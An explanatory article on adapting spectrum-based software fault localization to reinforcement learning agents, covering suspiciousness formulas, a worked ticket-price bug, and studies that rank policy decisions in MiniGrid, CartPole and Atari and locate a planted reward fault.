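# Localizing the causes of reinforcement learning agent failures with software fault localization methods

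## How spectrum-based fault localization works in programs

Spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) is a method for finding bugs in software. It takes a program that passes some tests and fails others, records which parts ran in each test, and ranks the parts by how strongly running them is associated with failure. A programmer then checks the highest-ranked parts first.

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behavior toward whatever earned more reward. Like programs, these agents can fail. A robot might drive into a wall, or a game-playing agent might walk into the same trap in every match. The cause is hard to find because no programmer wrote the behavior down. Since about 2021, a few researchers have tried to apply spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) to agents, ranking parts of an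 agent's run or training instead of lines of code. The method's weaknesses remain when it is applied to agents, but they are easiest to see in ordinary programs.

### From test runs to a suspiciousness score

Software engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, as de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016) explain in their survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*. A fault is the mistake in the code, an error is the wrong value that arises when the faulty code runs, and a failure is the wrong output that somebody notices. Localization means working back from the failure to the fault.

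*Spectrum-based Multiple Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2009) describes the input to SBFL as a table. Each row is one run of the program, and each column is one component, which can be a line, a function, a whole file or whatever else the engineer has chosen to rank. A cell holds 1 if the run used the component and 0 if it did not, and these cells together are called the coverage. One more column holds 1 for every run that failed and 0 for every run that passed. SBFL does not use the order in which components ran, the values they computed or the purpose of the program. It therefore takes little computation, but the missing information also explains most of its errors.

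For each component, four counts sum up the table:

- ef, the failing runs that used it
- nf, the failing runs that did not use it
- ep, the passing runs that used it
- np, the passing runs that did not use it

A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Dozens of formulas exist, and three come up again and again. With F for the total number of failing runs (ef + nf) and P for the total number of passing runs (ep + np), they are:

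```
Tarantula = (ef / F) / (ef / F + ep / P)
Ochiai    = ef / √(F × (ef + ep))
D*        = ef² / (ep + nf)
```

Tarantula compares the share of failing runs that used a component with the share of passing runs that used it, and gives the component 0.5 if the two are equal. Ochiai, a coefficient borrowed from molecular biology, is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs that used the component and the share of the component's runs that failed, so a high score requires both shares to be high. D* (read "D-star") raises the number of failing runs that used the component to an adjustable power, usually 2, and divides the result by the number of runs that are evidence against the component, which are the passing runs that used it and the failing runs that did not.

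A short program that computes the price of a ticket illustrates the arithmetic. Members should get 5 off, but the programmer mistakenly halved the price instead.

```
1  price = 20
2  if age < 18:
3      price = 10
4  if age >= 65:
5      price = 16
6  if member:
7      price = price / 2      # fault: should be price - 5
8  return price
```

Five tests cover different customers.

| Customer | Expected | Returned | Result | Lines run |
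|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, not a member | 20 | 20 | pass | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Child, not a member | 10 | 10 | pass | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Child, member | 5 | 5 | pass | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Adult, member | 15 | 10 | fail | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Senior, member | 11 | 8 | fail | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Both failing runs and one passing run used the discount on line 7, so the line's Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82. The same formula gives the scores for the other lines.

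| Line | ef | nf | ep | np | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (discount, faulty) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 4.00 |
| 5 (senior price) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 3 (child price) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ochiai and D* rank the faulty discount line first, but Tarantula ranks the senior price line first, even though that line is correct. Only one run executed the senior price line, and that run failed, which is enough for a perfect Tarantula score. Ochiai and D* penalize the line because the other failing run did not execute it. Adding a passing test in which a senior who is not a member pays 16 would correct Tarantula's ranking, lowering the senior price line's score to 0.67 and raising the discount line's to 0.80. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of tests at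 least as much as on the formula.

### Where the ranking breaks down

The run for the third customer in the example, the child who is a member, executed the faulty line but still produced the right price, because half of 10 and 10 minus 5 are both 5. Programmers call this coincidental correctness. The run counts in favor of the faulty line, even though a pass means only that the output was right on that input. Abreu and colleagues therefore do not treat a passing run as proof that the components involved in it are free of faults.

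All five tests ran lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so these lines have identical columns in the table and every formula gives them the same score. If the programmer had typed 22 instead of 20 on line 1, the scores would not have separated that line from the other four. This happens quite often in real code. *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities and should first subtract the largest number from each entry to keep the exponentials small. The faulty version adds it instead. For small inputs the result is the same and the tests pass, but for inputs around 1,000 the exponentials overflow and the tests fail. Every test runs the same lines in the same order, so the faulty line ties with all the others.

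Ties also make published results hard to compare, because the same ranking can look good or poor depending on which rank a tied fault is given. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) used the average position of the tied group. Yang and colleagues used the worst position because they held that a method should not gain from ties.

Most formulas also score each component on its own, as though a single fault had to account for every failure. Abreu and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an example with three functions, two of them faulty, and five runs, four of which fail. The sound function was used in two failing runs and no passing one, while each faulty function was used in two failing runs and the one passing run. Ochiai therefore gives the sound function 0.7 and the faulty ones 0.6 each. The same data are enough to identify both faults,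 because one failing run used only the first faulty function and another used only the second. Their tool, Barinel, uses this kind of reasoning. It finds the smallest sets of components that could explain every failing run, then estimates how probable each set is.

It is less clear how much harm the single-fault assumption does in practice. De Souza and colleagues report work in which simultaneous faults interfered with one another in 80% of the programs examined. The effort of finding the first fault grew by only about 2%, but the interference had a larger effect on finding the remaining faults. They also report a study of 72 open-source projects in which 82.5% of bug-fixing changes dealt with a single fault. A programmer who fixes one fault, reruns the tests and ranks again may therefore lose little by assuming a single fault.

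Faults of omission are a more serious problem. If the ticket program should have a rule for students but doesn't, no existing line is wrong, and a ranking of lines can only point to the code near where the rule should go. In Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs, about 30% of the fixes consist of adding new code. For these bugs, Pearson and colleagues had to mark by hand every place where the missing code could have gone.

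### How often the fault comes first

Until 2017, nearly all comparisons of formulas used artificial faults, either written by researchers or generated by a tool that makes small changes, such as turning a plus into a minus. Pearson and colleagues tested whether the conclusions carried over to real faults. They took ten published claims of the form "Ochiai beats Tarantula", reimplemented all the techniques on shared code, and tested them on 2,995 artificial faults in large Java programs. Seven of the ten claims held, though only three of the differences were more than negligible. On 310 real faults from the same programs, none of the claims held; four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference.

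They measured each formula by its EXAM score, the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements, so lower is better. On real faults, D* averaged 0.0404, Ochiai 0.0405 and Tarantula 0.0429. Such small differences hardly justify the attention researchers had given them. Once the researchers accounted for some bugs being harder than others, the choice of formula explained no more than 2% of the remaining variation. This result matters beyond Java because people who test fault localization on agents also often plant the faults themselves. Finding a planted fault is a fair first test of a method, but how several methods rank on planted faults may mean very little.

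An EXAM score of 0.04 means examining 4% of the program, which is thousands of lines in a large one, so programmers also want to know how often the faulty line ranks first. Yang and colleagues tested this on 809 real Python bugs. Tarantula ranked the faulty line first for 12.5% of them, Ochiai for 15.7% and D* for 15.9%. Ochiai ranked it in the top five for 62.7%. The evaluation is deliberately hard because every fault is a wrong expression inside a statement, the researchers removed bugs that crash on the faulty line itself, and tied lines all take the worst rank in the tie. In the 185 programs where the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines that the tests ran, Ochiai ranked it first 2.2% of the time.

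Ranking whole methods is easier than ranking lines, yet *SieveFL* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2026) quotes an earlier result in which Ochiai ranked a faulty method first for only 80 of 395 Defects4J bugs, about one in five. In *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Kapugama (2026) generated tests automatically from a single failing input for each of 136 small programs. Ranking statements from those tests was close to picking them at random, because the tests ran the same lines and the method relies on differences between tests. The rankings improved considerably when they also used which conditions had been true or false, since these did vary from test to test.

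A simulation in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) supports this. It used 2,880 artificial programs with one planted fault each. Ochiai ranked the fault first in 29% of them, D* in 27% and Tarantula in 18%. The size of the group tied with the fault predicted whether Ochiai would find it better than anything else the researchers measured. When applying SBFL to something new, choosing components that some runs use and others do not probably matters more than choosing the formula.

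### Agents, and where the cause of a failure may lie

In reinforcement learning an agent deals with an environment, which may be a simulator, a game, a website or the physical world. At each step it receives a state, a description of the present situation, and picks an action. The environment answers with a new state and a reward, a number that says how good the step was. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One run from start to end is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the return, often with a discount on later rewards:

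```
return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …      with γ between 0 and 1
```

Training consists of collecting many episodes, called rollouts in this context, and adjusting the network to make actions followed by a high return more likely.

Very little of the ticket-price example transfers directly to agents. A test has an expected output, but for an agent somebody has to decide what counts as failing, such as missing the goal or getting a return below some threshold. Changing that threshold changes all four counts. Many policies and environments are also random, so a bad action may end well in one episode and badly in the next, a form of coincidental correctness that no fixed test suite can eliminate. Ranking the lines of the policy's own code is pointless, because a neural network typically runs the same operations at every step of every episode, whether the episode succeeds or fails, and so all the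 lines would tie.

So the components have to be something else, and the choice depends on where one thinks the cause lies. For example, a delivery robot might get stuck in front of a locked door.

The cause of a failure may be a decision during the run, such as a robot turning left at a junction when it should have turned right. In that case, the states the robot passed through or the steps it took can serve as components. Episodes differ in both, so coverage varies between them, as SBFL requires. The earliest work on agents scored a policy's decisions by replacing some of them with a default action.

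Agents built on language models often keep notes from earlier tasks and look some of them up when a new task begins. If one of these notes lists the door as always open, the agent's decision at the junction was reasonable and the fault is in the note. Because each run retrieves only some of the notes, the record of retrievals again gives a usable coverage table.

The fault may also lie in the training data. For example, the door may have been open in every training episode. SBFL has difficulty with this kind of fault because a trained network carries the combined effect of all its training episodes, so every run of the finished policy "uses" every episode. The episodes' columns in the table are therefore identical, like those of the five lines that every customer's ticket went through, and no formula can distinguish them. Getting any contrast requires several policies trained on different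 data, which is the idea behind leave-one-out retraining.

Finally, the environment or the training program may contain an ordinary bug. For example, the reward function might reward distance covered instead of parcels delivered. SBFL was designed to locate this kind of fault in a line of code, but this line runs at every step of every training episode, and the failure appears only later, in the behavior of a policy that learned what the faulty code rewarded.

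One failure can have causes in more than one of these places. For example, an agent may make a bad decision at the junction because its training set had no locked doors. Identifying the decision is more useful for rescuing this run, but an engineer who wants to prevent the same failure in future runs should look at the training set.

### Going with failure and causing it

Suppose the robot reaches the locked door, then repeatedly backs up and tries again. If this backing up occurs in every failing episode and no successful one, all three formulas would put it at the top of the list. But backing up only accompanies the failure, and if an engineer forbids it, the robot will stand at the door instead. Changing the robot's turn at the junction, several steps earlier, would prevent the failure.

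In programs, too, a high suspiciousness score shows that a component is associated with failure, but the component may not be the cause. De Souza and colleagues give the example of exception-handling code, which runs after something has already gone wrong and so may appear only in failing runs even when it is not at fault. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality-Based Fault Localization* that programmers want to know the cause. Finding it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing a component and rerunning the program.

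In the ticket program, replacing the division on line 7 with "price - 5" makes all five tests pass, which is strong evidence that line 7 is faulty. Other changes are less conclusive. If line 1 sets the price to 30, the adult member also pays the correct 15, but the test for the adult who is not a member breaks. If line 5 sets the senior price to 22, the senior member pays the correct 11 and no test breaks, because no test covers seniors without a membership. An intervention shows that some change to a component prevents some failure, but it doesn't establish that the component was wrong.

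Navaratnarajah and colleagues build their definition on this kind of experiment. A cause, for them, is a smallest set of components whose change alters the outcome, and a component's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. A line that can alter the outcome alone has responsibility 1; a line that needs two others to change with it has one third. Sets are necessary because of three situations that defeat both coverage counts and single changes:

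- over-determination, where two faults are each sufficient for the failure and repairing either alone changes nothing
- pre-emption, where one fault brings the run down before another has its chance
- masking, where later code hides or corrects the effect of a fault

The number of sets doubles with every component, so their tool, SoftRex, tries only a sample of changes. On 827 Java bugs, responsibility alone ranked the fault first in 50 cases. Penalizing changes that broke passing tests, like the 30 on line 1, raised that to 75. Also favoring small changes raised it to 103, compared with 89 for the best of eight rival formulas using the same set of changes. Intervention alone was therefore not very good at singling out the fault, and the two adjustments accounted for about half of the successes.

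Altering a program's statements does not always locate faults better than counting the tests that run them. Pearson and colleagues included two techniques, MUSE and Metallaxis, that alter each statement many times and record which tests change their result. On artificial faults, Metallaxis had the best average EXAM score of all seven techniques. On real faults, it averaged 0.075 and MUSE 0.206, both well behind D* at 0.040 (lower is better). Part of the reason is that an artificial fault is often a single small change that another small change can exactly undo, which is seldom true of real faults. About a tenth of the real faults also involved statements that the tool could not alter, and those statements were ranked last. Metallaxis still had the best average rank when the techniques were compared on each fault separately, because a few very bad results had worsened its mean score. Computing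 the scores for all the faults took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

Replacing a suspect line and rerunning the tests gives much stronger evidence than a coverage score. Yang and colleagues had a language model propose a suspect line and its replacement, then reran the tests. When the replacement made every test pass, the line was the faulty one in 93.6% of cases. In the other cases, roughly one in sixteen, the program passed every test even though the replacement was on the wrong line, like the 22 on line 5.

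For an agent, the equivalent experiment is to put the robot back at the junction, make it turn right, and see whether it delivers the parcel. This is easy in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but much harder in a real corridor. If the robot sometimes succeeds after turning left, one success after turning right proves little, so the experimenter has to repeat both versions many times to compare them reliably.

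## Ranking a policy's decisions by replacing them: MiniGrid, CartPole and Atari

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, tested all of a policy's decisions, rather than one that somebody already suspected, as in the experiment with the robot at the junction. They ran a trained agent thousands of times, overruled a random selection of its decisions in each run, and used SBFL formulas to rank the states by how the runs ended. When the final version appeared in 2021, they knew of no earlier use of SBFL in reinforcement learning. Their goal was to explain policies rather than debug agents. They suspected that most of a trained policy's decisions make little difference, and they wanted to find the few that matter so that people could understand the policy by studying only those.

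### Overruling the policy at random

The user first chooses a default action to replace the policy's decision, such as continuing in the same direction for a car. In the main experiments, the default was to repeat the previous action. The user also chooses the pass condition that separates successful runs from failed ones.

The first time the agent enters a state in a run, a random draw decides whether it follows its policy there or takes the default action. The probability of the default action is the mutation rate. The result holds for that state for the rest of the run, and the next run uses new draws. Pouget and colleagues call such a run a mutant execution, because software testers call a deliberately altered program a mutant. Making the draw only when the agent enters a state avoids altering states it never reaches.

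The counts are useful only if the same state appears in many runs, and two frames of an Atari game are rarely identical. An abstraction function therefore gives similar states the same label. For the Atari games, the researchers shrank each frame to 18 by 14 gray pixels with a few levels of brightness. In CartPole, they rounded the four numbers that describe the cart and the pole and dropped their signs, so a left-leaning pole that is falling further gets the same label as one that is swinging back up, although the two may need different pushes.

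| Environment | Task | Runs | Mutation rate | A run passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Cross a small grid to a goal through a gap in a wall | 5,000 | 0.2 | the reward is at least 0.8 |
| CartPole | Push a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps | 5,000 | 0.4 | the pole stays up to the end |
| Atari | 23 video games | 1,000 per game | 0.2 | the reward reaches a level set for each game |

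If the mutation rate is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, the runs contain too few replaced decisions to learn from. The researchers set the rates by hand and aimed for pass conditions that gave a mix of passes and failures. But the appendix lists a reward of 0 or more as the pass condition for 14 of the 23 Atari games. Every run would pass in a game such as Breakout, where the score cannot go below zero, so either the researchers rescaled the rewards or they used different conditions. The appendix also gives two different numbers of runs per game, 1,000 and 500.

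### Which outcome plays the part of failure

A program's run either executes a line or skips it. An agent makes some decision in every state it visits, so Pouget and colleagues had to change the meaning of "used". In their version, a run uses a state if the agent followed its policy there, and does not use it if the agent took the default action. Runs that never reached the state do not count. The four counts for a state are then:

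- ef, the failing runs in which the agent followed its policy there
- nf, the failing runs in which it took the default action there
- ep, the passing runs in which it followed its policy there
- np, the passing runs in which it took the default action there

With these counts, the formulas seem to rank states backward. They all give a higher score when ef is higher, so states rank high when following the policy there is associated with failure. Yet the researchers treat the top-ranked states as those where the policy's decisions are most valuable. In an invented example, an agent in a grid reaches each of three states in 100 runs, and the mutation rate is 0.2.

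| State | Policy followed: passes / failures | Default taken: passes / failures | Tarantula as written | Tarantula, outcomes swapped | Ochiai, outcomes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning toward the gap | 56 / 24 | 2 / 18 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Middle of a corridor | 48 / 32 | 12 / 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One step from the goal | 76 / 4 | 19 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

At the turn, following the policy raises the pass rate from 10% to 70%. In the other two states it makes no difference, because repeating the last step forward works just as well. Tarantula as written ranks the turn last. Swapping passing and failing runs in Tarantula's formula changes every score x into 1 − x, which reverses the order and puts the turn first.

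Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions a swap, but the results reported below hardly make sense without one or some equivalent reversal. Without it, the ranking should have done worse than a random order, but it did much better. An example in the appendix also fits this reading. If the condition for a car is "was there a crash?", the ranking is meant to show which decisions most influenced crashing. The outcome that meets the condition, good or bad, then has the role that failure has in ordinary debugging.

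The same mismatch appears in earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) covered random parts of a picture and checked whether a neural network still gave it the same label. As written, their formulas favor pixels that were visible when the label changed, but the method uses the top-ranked pixels to restore the original label. They admit to "slightly abusing the notions of passing and failing tests".

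### What the random draw adds

In ordinary SBFL, the test input determines both which lines run and whether the test fails. In a mutant execution, chance alone decides whether the agent follows its policy in a given state, so the runs in which it does and the runs in which it doesn't are alike on average up to that point. If one group then passes more often than chance can explain, the replacement caused the difference, as in a randomized medical trial. Excluding the runs that never reached the state doesn't bias the comparison, because the agent reaches the state before the random choice.

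This makes the method an experiment, but it measures how much a decision matters to a partly disabled policy. At a mutation rate of 0.2, the default action also replaces about a fifth of the agent's other decisions, so a mistake that the intact policy would easily recover from may appear to cause failure. The samples can also be small. If the agent reached a state in 50 of 1,000 runs, it took the default action there in only about ten, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

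The formulas discard some of the information from the experiment. The simplest measure of a decision's effect is the pass rate with the policy's action minus the pass rate with the default. In the invented example, it is 0.60 for the turn and zero for the other two states. Ochiai still ranks the last step before the goal above the turn, because its score rises with the pass rate itself and agents that get that close nearly always succeed. Wong-II, another of the four formulas that Pouget and colleagues used, becomes ep − ef after the swap, which gives the last step 72 and the turn 32. It also grows with the number of visits, whatever the decision's effect. Tarantula does not rank the last step above the turn here, because it compares shares. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a state, but it does not measure how much the decision there matters.

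### Testing the ranking with pruned policies

Nobody knows how the decisions in an Atari game truly rank in importance, so Pouget and colleagues tested their ranking indirectly. They built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action in all others, without retraining. They started with the default action everywhere and restored the original decisions in rank order until the agent regained 90% of its original reward. For Atari, they counted only the reward above that of random play. With a good ranking, the agent should reach 90% after few states are restored.

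The table gives some of their results, with a random ranking for comparison. The last two columns show how often the pruned agent still followed the original policy.

| Environment | States restored, SBFL | States restored, random | Steps under original policy, SBFL | Steps under original policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
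| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

SBFL clearly beats a random order when measured by the share of states in which the policy's decisions can be replaced. But many states are rare, so a policy can be replaced in most states and still choose the action in nearly every step. In StarGunner, the policy's decisions were replaced in 60% of the states, yet the agent still followed the original policy in 99% of its steps. The agent also followed the original policy in more than 90% of its steps in nine of the 17 Atari games where it regained 90% of the reward. CartPole is much better evidence that most decisions are dispensable, since the agent needed its policy in only 22% of its steps.

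The researchers report both measures because they also tried ranking states by how often the agent visits them. That ranking did well on the share of states, but only because it left the policy's decisions in place as often as possible. SBFL's scores followed the pattern one would expect from a ranking of importance. In CartPole, it gave higher scores to states in which the pole was close to falling, although the pole is usually near the middle. In MiniGrid, it gave higher scores to places where the agent has to turn than to straight stretches.

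The comparison with the random ranking somewhat favors SBFL, because the researchers calculated four rankings, one for each formula, and took the best result at each point. An engineer with a new agent would have to pick a formula in advance or test all four. However, this advantage cannot explain the larger gaps. The result for random rankings varied by about two percentage points in CartPole and hardly at all in Breakout, so the best of four random rankings would not have done much better than one.

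In six games, Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge, the agent never regained 90% of its reward, even with the policy restored in every ranked state. Pruned policies take the default action in any state that did not come up during the ranking. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were of this kind, and it recovered only 30% of its reward. More runs would help, but the researchers think a better abstraction is more practical. For Breakout, they tried one that recorded only the positions of the ball and the paddle. The agent then needed its policy in 41% of steps instead of 54%, but in 40% of states instead of 10%.

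The ranking can also depend on the default action, because a state counts as "important" when that particular action would do badly there. The researchers repeated the experiments with a random action as the default. Most games changed little, and they concluded that the choice did not affect their findings. In Breakout, however, the share of states needed rose from 10% to 37%, and in Pong the share of steps under the original policy rose from 42% to 96%. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, the agent no longer regained 90%.

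However, the method is quick to run and needs no access to the neural network's internals. Ranking took about ten minutes for CartPole and between 21 and 36 minutes for each Atari game.

### Scoring the effect itself

If the runs are an experiment, one could skip the SBFL formulas and rank decisions by their estimated effects. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, did this. They define the causal effect of taking action a in state s at time t as:

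```
C(s, a) = V(a at time t) − average of V(a′ at time t) over random actions a′
```

Here V is the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent takes the given action at time t and follows its policy at every other step. If the expected return is 0.9 with the policy's own action and 0.5 on average with a random one, the causal effect is 0.4. Unlike a suspiciousness score, the causal effect directly measures how much expected return the policy's action adds over a random one. It also needs no threshold between passing and failing, and its definition changes the policy only at time t.

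McNamee and Chockler compared the two rankings in 20 MiniGrid environments where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. They built pruned policies from each ranking, using random actions as the default. They describe the performance as comparable and acknowledge that the causal ranking brought no overall improvement, but they argue for it because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

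The two scores can draw on this test even if one is a better estimate of the causal effect. Pruning depends only on the order of the states, so a score can be badly wrong about the size of every effect and still do well. Pruning also replaces many decisions together, while the causal effect is that of replacing one. Suppose the agent can avoid the lava by turning at either of two places. Replacing one turn does no harm, so each has a causal effect of zero, but a pruned policy that replaces both sends the agent into the lava. This is the same over-determination that keeps single changes to a program from revealing a cause. McNamee and Chockler leave such interactions to future work.

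In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) ranked groups of states. In one set of runs, they replaced most of the policy's decisions and recorded which of the remaining ones occurred in successful runs. In a second set, they replaced few decisions and recorded which replacements occurred in failed runs. This design avoids confusion about which outcome counts as failure. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding things that vary together, to identify groups of states from these records. They restored the policy's decisions in one group at a time, measured the reward, and ranked the groups by it.

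In two Atari games, Bowling and Krull, the groups regained most of the reward with noticeably fewer states than SBFL needed. In many other games, they beat either SBFL or the ranking by visits, but not both. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods on each policy. This is sensible advice for simplifying a policy, but it is less helpful for finding a cause, because the engineer then has no reward curve to show which ranking was right.

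### Important decisions and wrong ones

All these rankings call a decision important if the replacement would have done worse, whereas a decision is wrong if some other action would have done better. A car's decision to brake for a pedestrian, for example, is both very important and correct. An engineer who looks for the cause of a failure at the top of an importance ranking will therefore probably find mostly good decisions.

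Pouget and colleagues have some evidence of this from CartPole. They compared a fully trained policy, which earned the maximum reward of 200, with one whose training they had stopped early, which earned 97 on average. They ranked the states by applying Tarantula to the fully trained policy, then checked how often the two policies chose the same action. The two policies agreed on 80% of actions in the top 10% of states, compared with about 64% over all states. Pouget and colleagues infer that training gets the most important decisions right first, and that the difference between the policies lies mostly in the lower-ranked states.

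The first inference is reasonable, but the figures are not enough to support the second. CartPole has only two actions, so two policies choosing uniformly at random would agree half the time. And a bad policy that disagrees with a good one on a fifth of its actions in the most important states might drop the pole for that reason alone. Counting agreements can't settle this. One would have to give the bad policy the good policy's actions, first in the high-ranked states and then in the low-ranked ones, and see which change keeps the pole up.

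Wrong decisions should rank near the bottom. Where the default action does better than the policy's own, following the policy is associated with failure, so the swapped score is low. Without the swap, the formulas would rank these states first, which is the order needed for debugging. The causal effect of such a decision is negative for the same reason. Either method could therefore find faults, but only mistakes that the default action corrects. Suppose the robot should turn right at the junction but turns left, and the default is to drive straight into a wall. The robot fails either way, so its wrong turn appears unimportant. A random default would sometimes make it turn right, but would require more runs.

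Neither Pouget and colleagues nor McNamee and Chockler report planting a bad decision in a good policy and checking where it ranked, though such a test was possible. Their pruning experiments show that the rankings can identify decisions worth keeping, but not how well the rankings would identify a decision that needs changing.

More recent work uses importance only to decide where to look, and a separate check to find out whether the policy is wrong there. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, start from a model of the environment that gives the probability of every next state after every action. For each state and action, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe if the agent takes that action and the best possible ones afterward. The importance of a state is the largest difference between any two actions:

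```
importance(s) = max over actions a, a′ of [ safe(s, a) − safe(s, a′) ]
```

A state at the edge of a cliff, where one step forward means a certain fall and one step back is safe, has an importance of 1 whatever the policy does there. The algorithm then looks up the policy's choice in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions from the model and recalculates. If the policy steps forward at the edge, an agent that reaches it will fall even if its decisions elsewhere are perfect, and the algorithm marks the state as unsafe. The states leading to the edge then become more important, so the algorithm tests them next, and the unsafe region grows backward from the cliff.

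It also calculates the worst case, in which the agent makes the most dangerous choice in every state not yet checked. If even that case is safe enough, the method proves the state safe without checking every decision that might follow. Pranger and colleagues can therefore tell a correct decision at the cliff from a fatal one, which an importance score alone cannot do. However, their method needs a model with a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, whereas Pouget and colleagues needed only an environment in which to run the agent. The proofs hold only as far as the model is accurate. For very large models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test a fraction of each group, which saves time but can miss unsafe decisions.

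## Finding regions of the state space linked to failure: a planted reward fault and robot arms

Pouget and colleagues identified which decisions matter by randomly overriding the policy. It takes less work to record the states the agent visits in ordinary episodes and look for those it visits more often in bad episodes than in good ones. This is also closer to SBFL in programs, because visiting a state in an episode corresponds to running a line of code in a test. But without the random overrides, a high score shows only that visiting a state is associated with failure.

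### A planted fault in the reward

Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in CartPole and in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a rocket. They call the method SBFL4RL. The states in both games are continuous, so the researchers also had to group similar ones. They divided the range of one state variable into 20 bins, using the pole's angle in CartPole and the rocket's horizontal position in LunarLander. The bins are the components, and an episode covers a bin if it enters it at least once.

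They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes from random starting states and sorted the episodes by return. The lower half counted as failing and the upper half as passing. To score the bins they used Ochiai2, which differs from Ochiai in also giving weight to the passing runs that did not use a component:

```
Ochiai2 = ef × np / √((ef + ep) × (nf + np) × (ef + nf) × (ep + np))
```

A bin scores 1 if every failing episode visits it and no passing episode does. If visits are unrelated to the outcome, the bin scores at most 0.25.

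The planted fault was a reward of −25 in bin 9. In CartPole, where every step normally earns 1, this bin covers pole angles between −0.022 and 0 radians, just to one side of vertical. The researchers trained 30 agents per game with the faulty reward and ranked the bins separately for each agent. In both games, bin 9 ranked at or near the top. The researchers plot the ranks but don't report an average or how often the bin came first.

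Bins 8 and 10 also ranked high, although their rewards were correct. The pole's angle changes gradually, so an episode that enters bin 9 usually passes through a neighboring bin just before or after. The neighbors therefore have nearly the same coverage as bin 9, much like lines of code that always run together. This is only a small problem for a tester, because the ranking still points to the right range of angles.

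The choice of variable matters more. Morán and colleagues divided up the same variable in which they had planted the fault, so they had only 20 candidates to search. An engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which variable to divide. CartPole's state has four variables, and dividing each into 20 bins gives 160,000 combinations, far too many for 100 episodes to cover.

### Whether the test was too easy

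The returns that separate passing from failing episodes seem to include the planted penalty. CartPole's correct reward can never produce a negative return, but returns in the paper's worked example go as low as −68. A ten-step episode has exactly this return if three steps incur the penalty (7 − 75 = −68). Each penalized step lowers the return by 26 points, while returns in the upper half differ by at most two, so a visit to the faulty angle is enough to put an episode in the lower half.

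This makes the test much easier than it looks. The ranking would probably find bin 9 even for an agent that had never trained on the faulty reward, because the penalty lowers the return during the test itself. An engineer could also find the −25 without the ranking, by averaging the logged rewards in each bin. The experiment shows that the method can find a state that directly lowers the return, but not that it can trace learned behavior back to the fault that caused it.

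The figures in the worked example are also hard to reconcile. Bin 9 was visited in 48 episodes and avoided in 51, and the upper half also contained 51 episodes. If these were the same 51 episodes, Ochiai2 would be close to 1, but the paper reports 0.33. That score fits a much weaker link, with about 27 of the visits in the lower half and 21 in the upper half. One possible reason is that the example describes the penalty as applying at an angle of −0.02, so an episode might cross another part of the bin without incurring it.

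Even the returns in the upper half are only between 8 and 10, while the fully trained CartPole agent of Pouget and colleagues earned 200. The pole takes about eight to ten steps to fall if the agent keeps pushing in one direction. The agent had probably learned that balancing the pole means repeatedly passing through the penalized angle, and that dropping it incurs a smaller penalty. So the "passing" episodes were also failures by any ordinary standard. Splitting at the median hides this because it labels half of the episodes as passing however badly the agent does.

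A harder test would keep the faulty reward during training but label episodes by how long the pole stays up. The ranking might then not even link bin 9 to failure, because a long episode keeps the pole near vertical and so must pass through the bin, whereas a pole that falls straight to the other side never enters it. The original design is defensible because a real bug in a reward function would often distort the test returns too, so a tester may have no better labels. Still, a tester who can define success without the reward should label episodes that way.

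### Robot arms in a grid of cubes

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used such a definition, under which an episode succeeded if a robot arm lifted an object by at least 2 centimeters and kept it there for five simulation frames. Vision-language-action models controlled the arm. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and output the arm's next movements. They commonly learn from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards, but the method still applies because it needs only the arm's path and the outcome.

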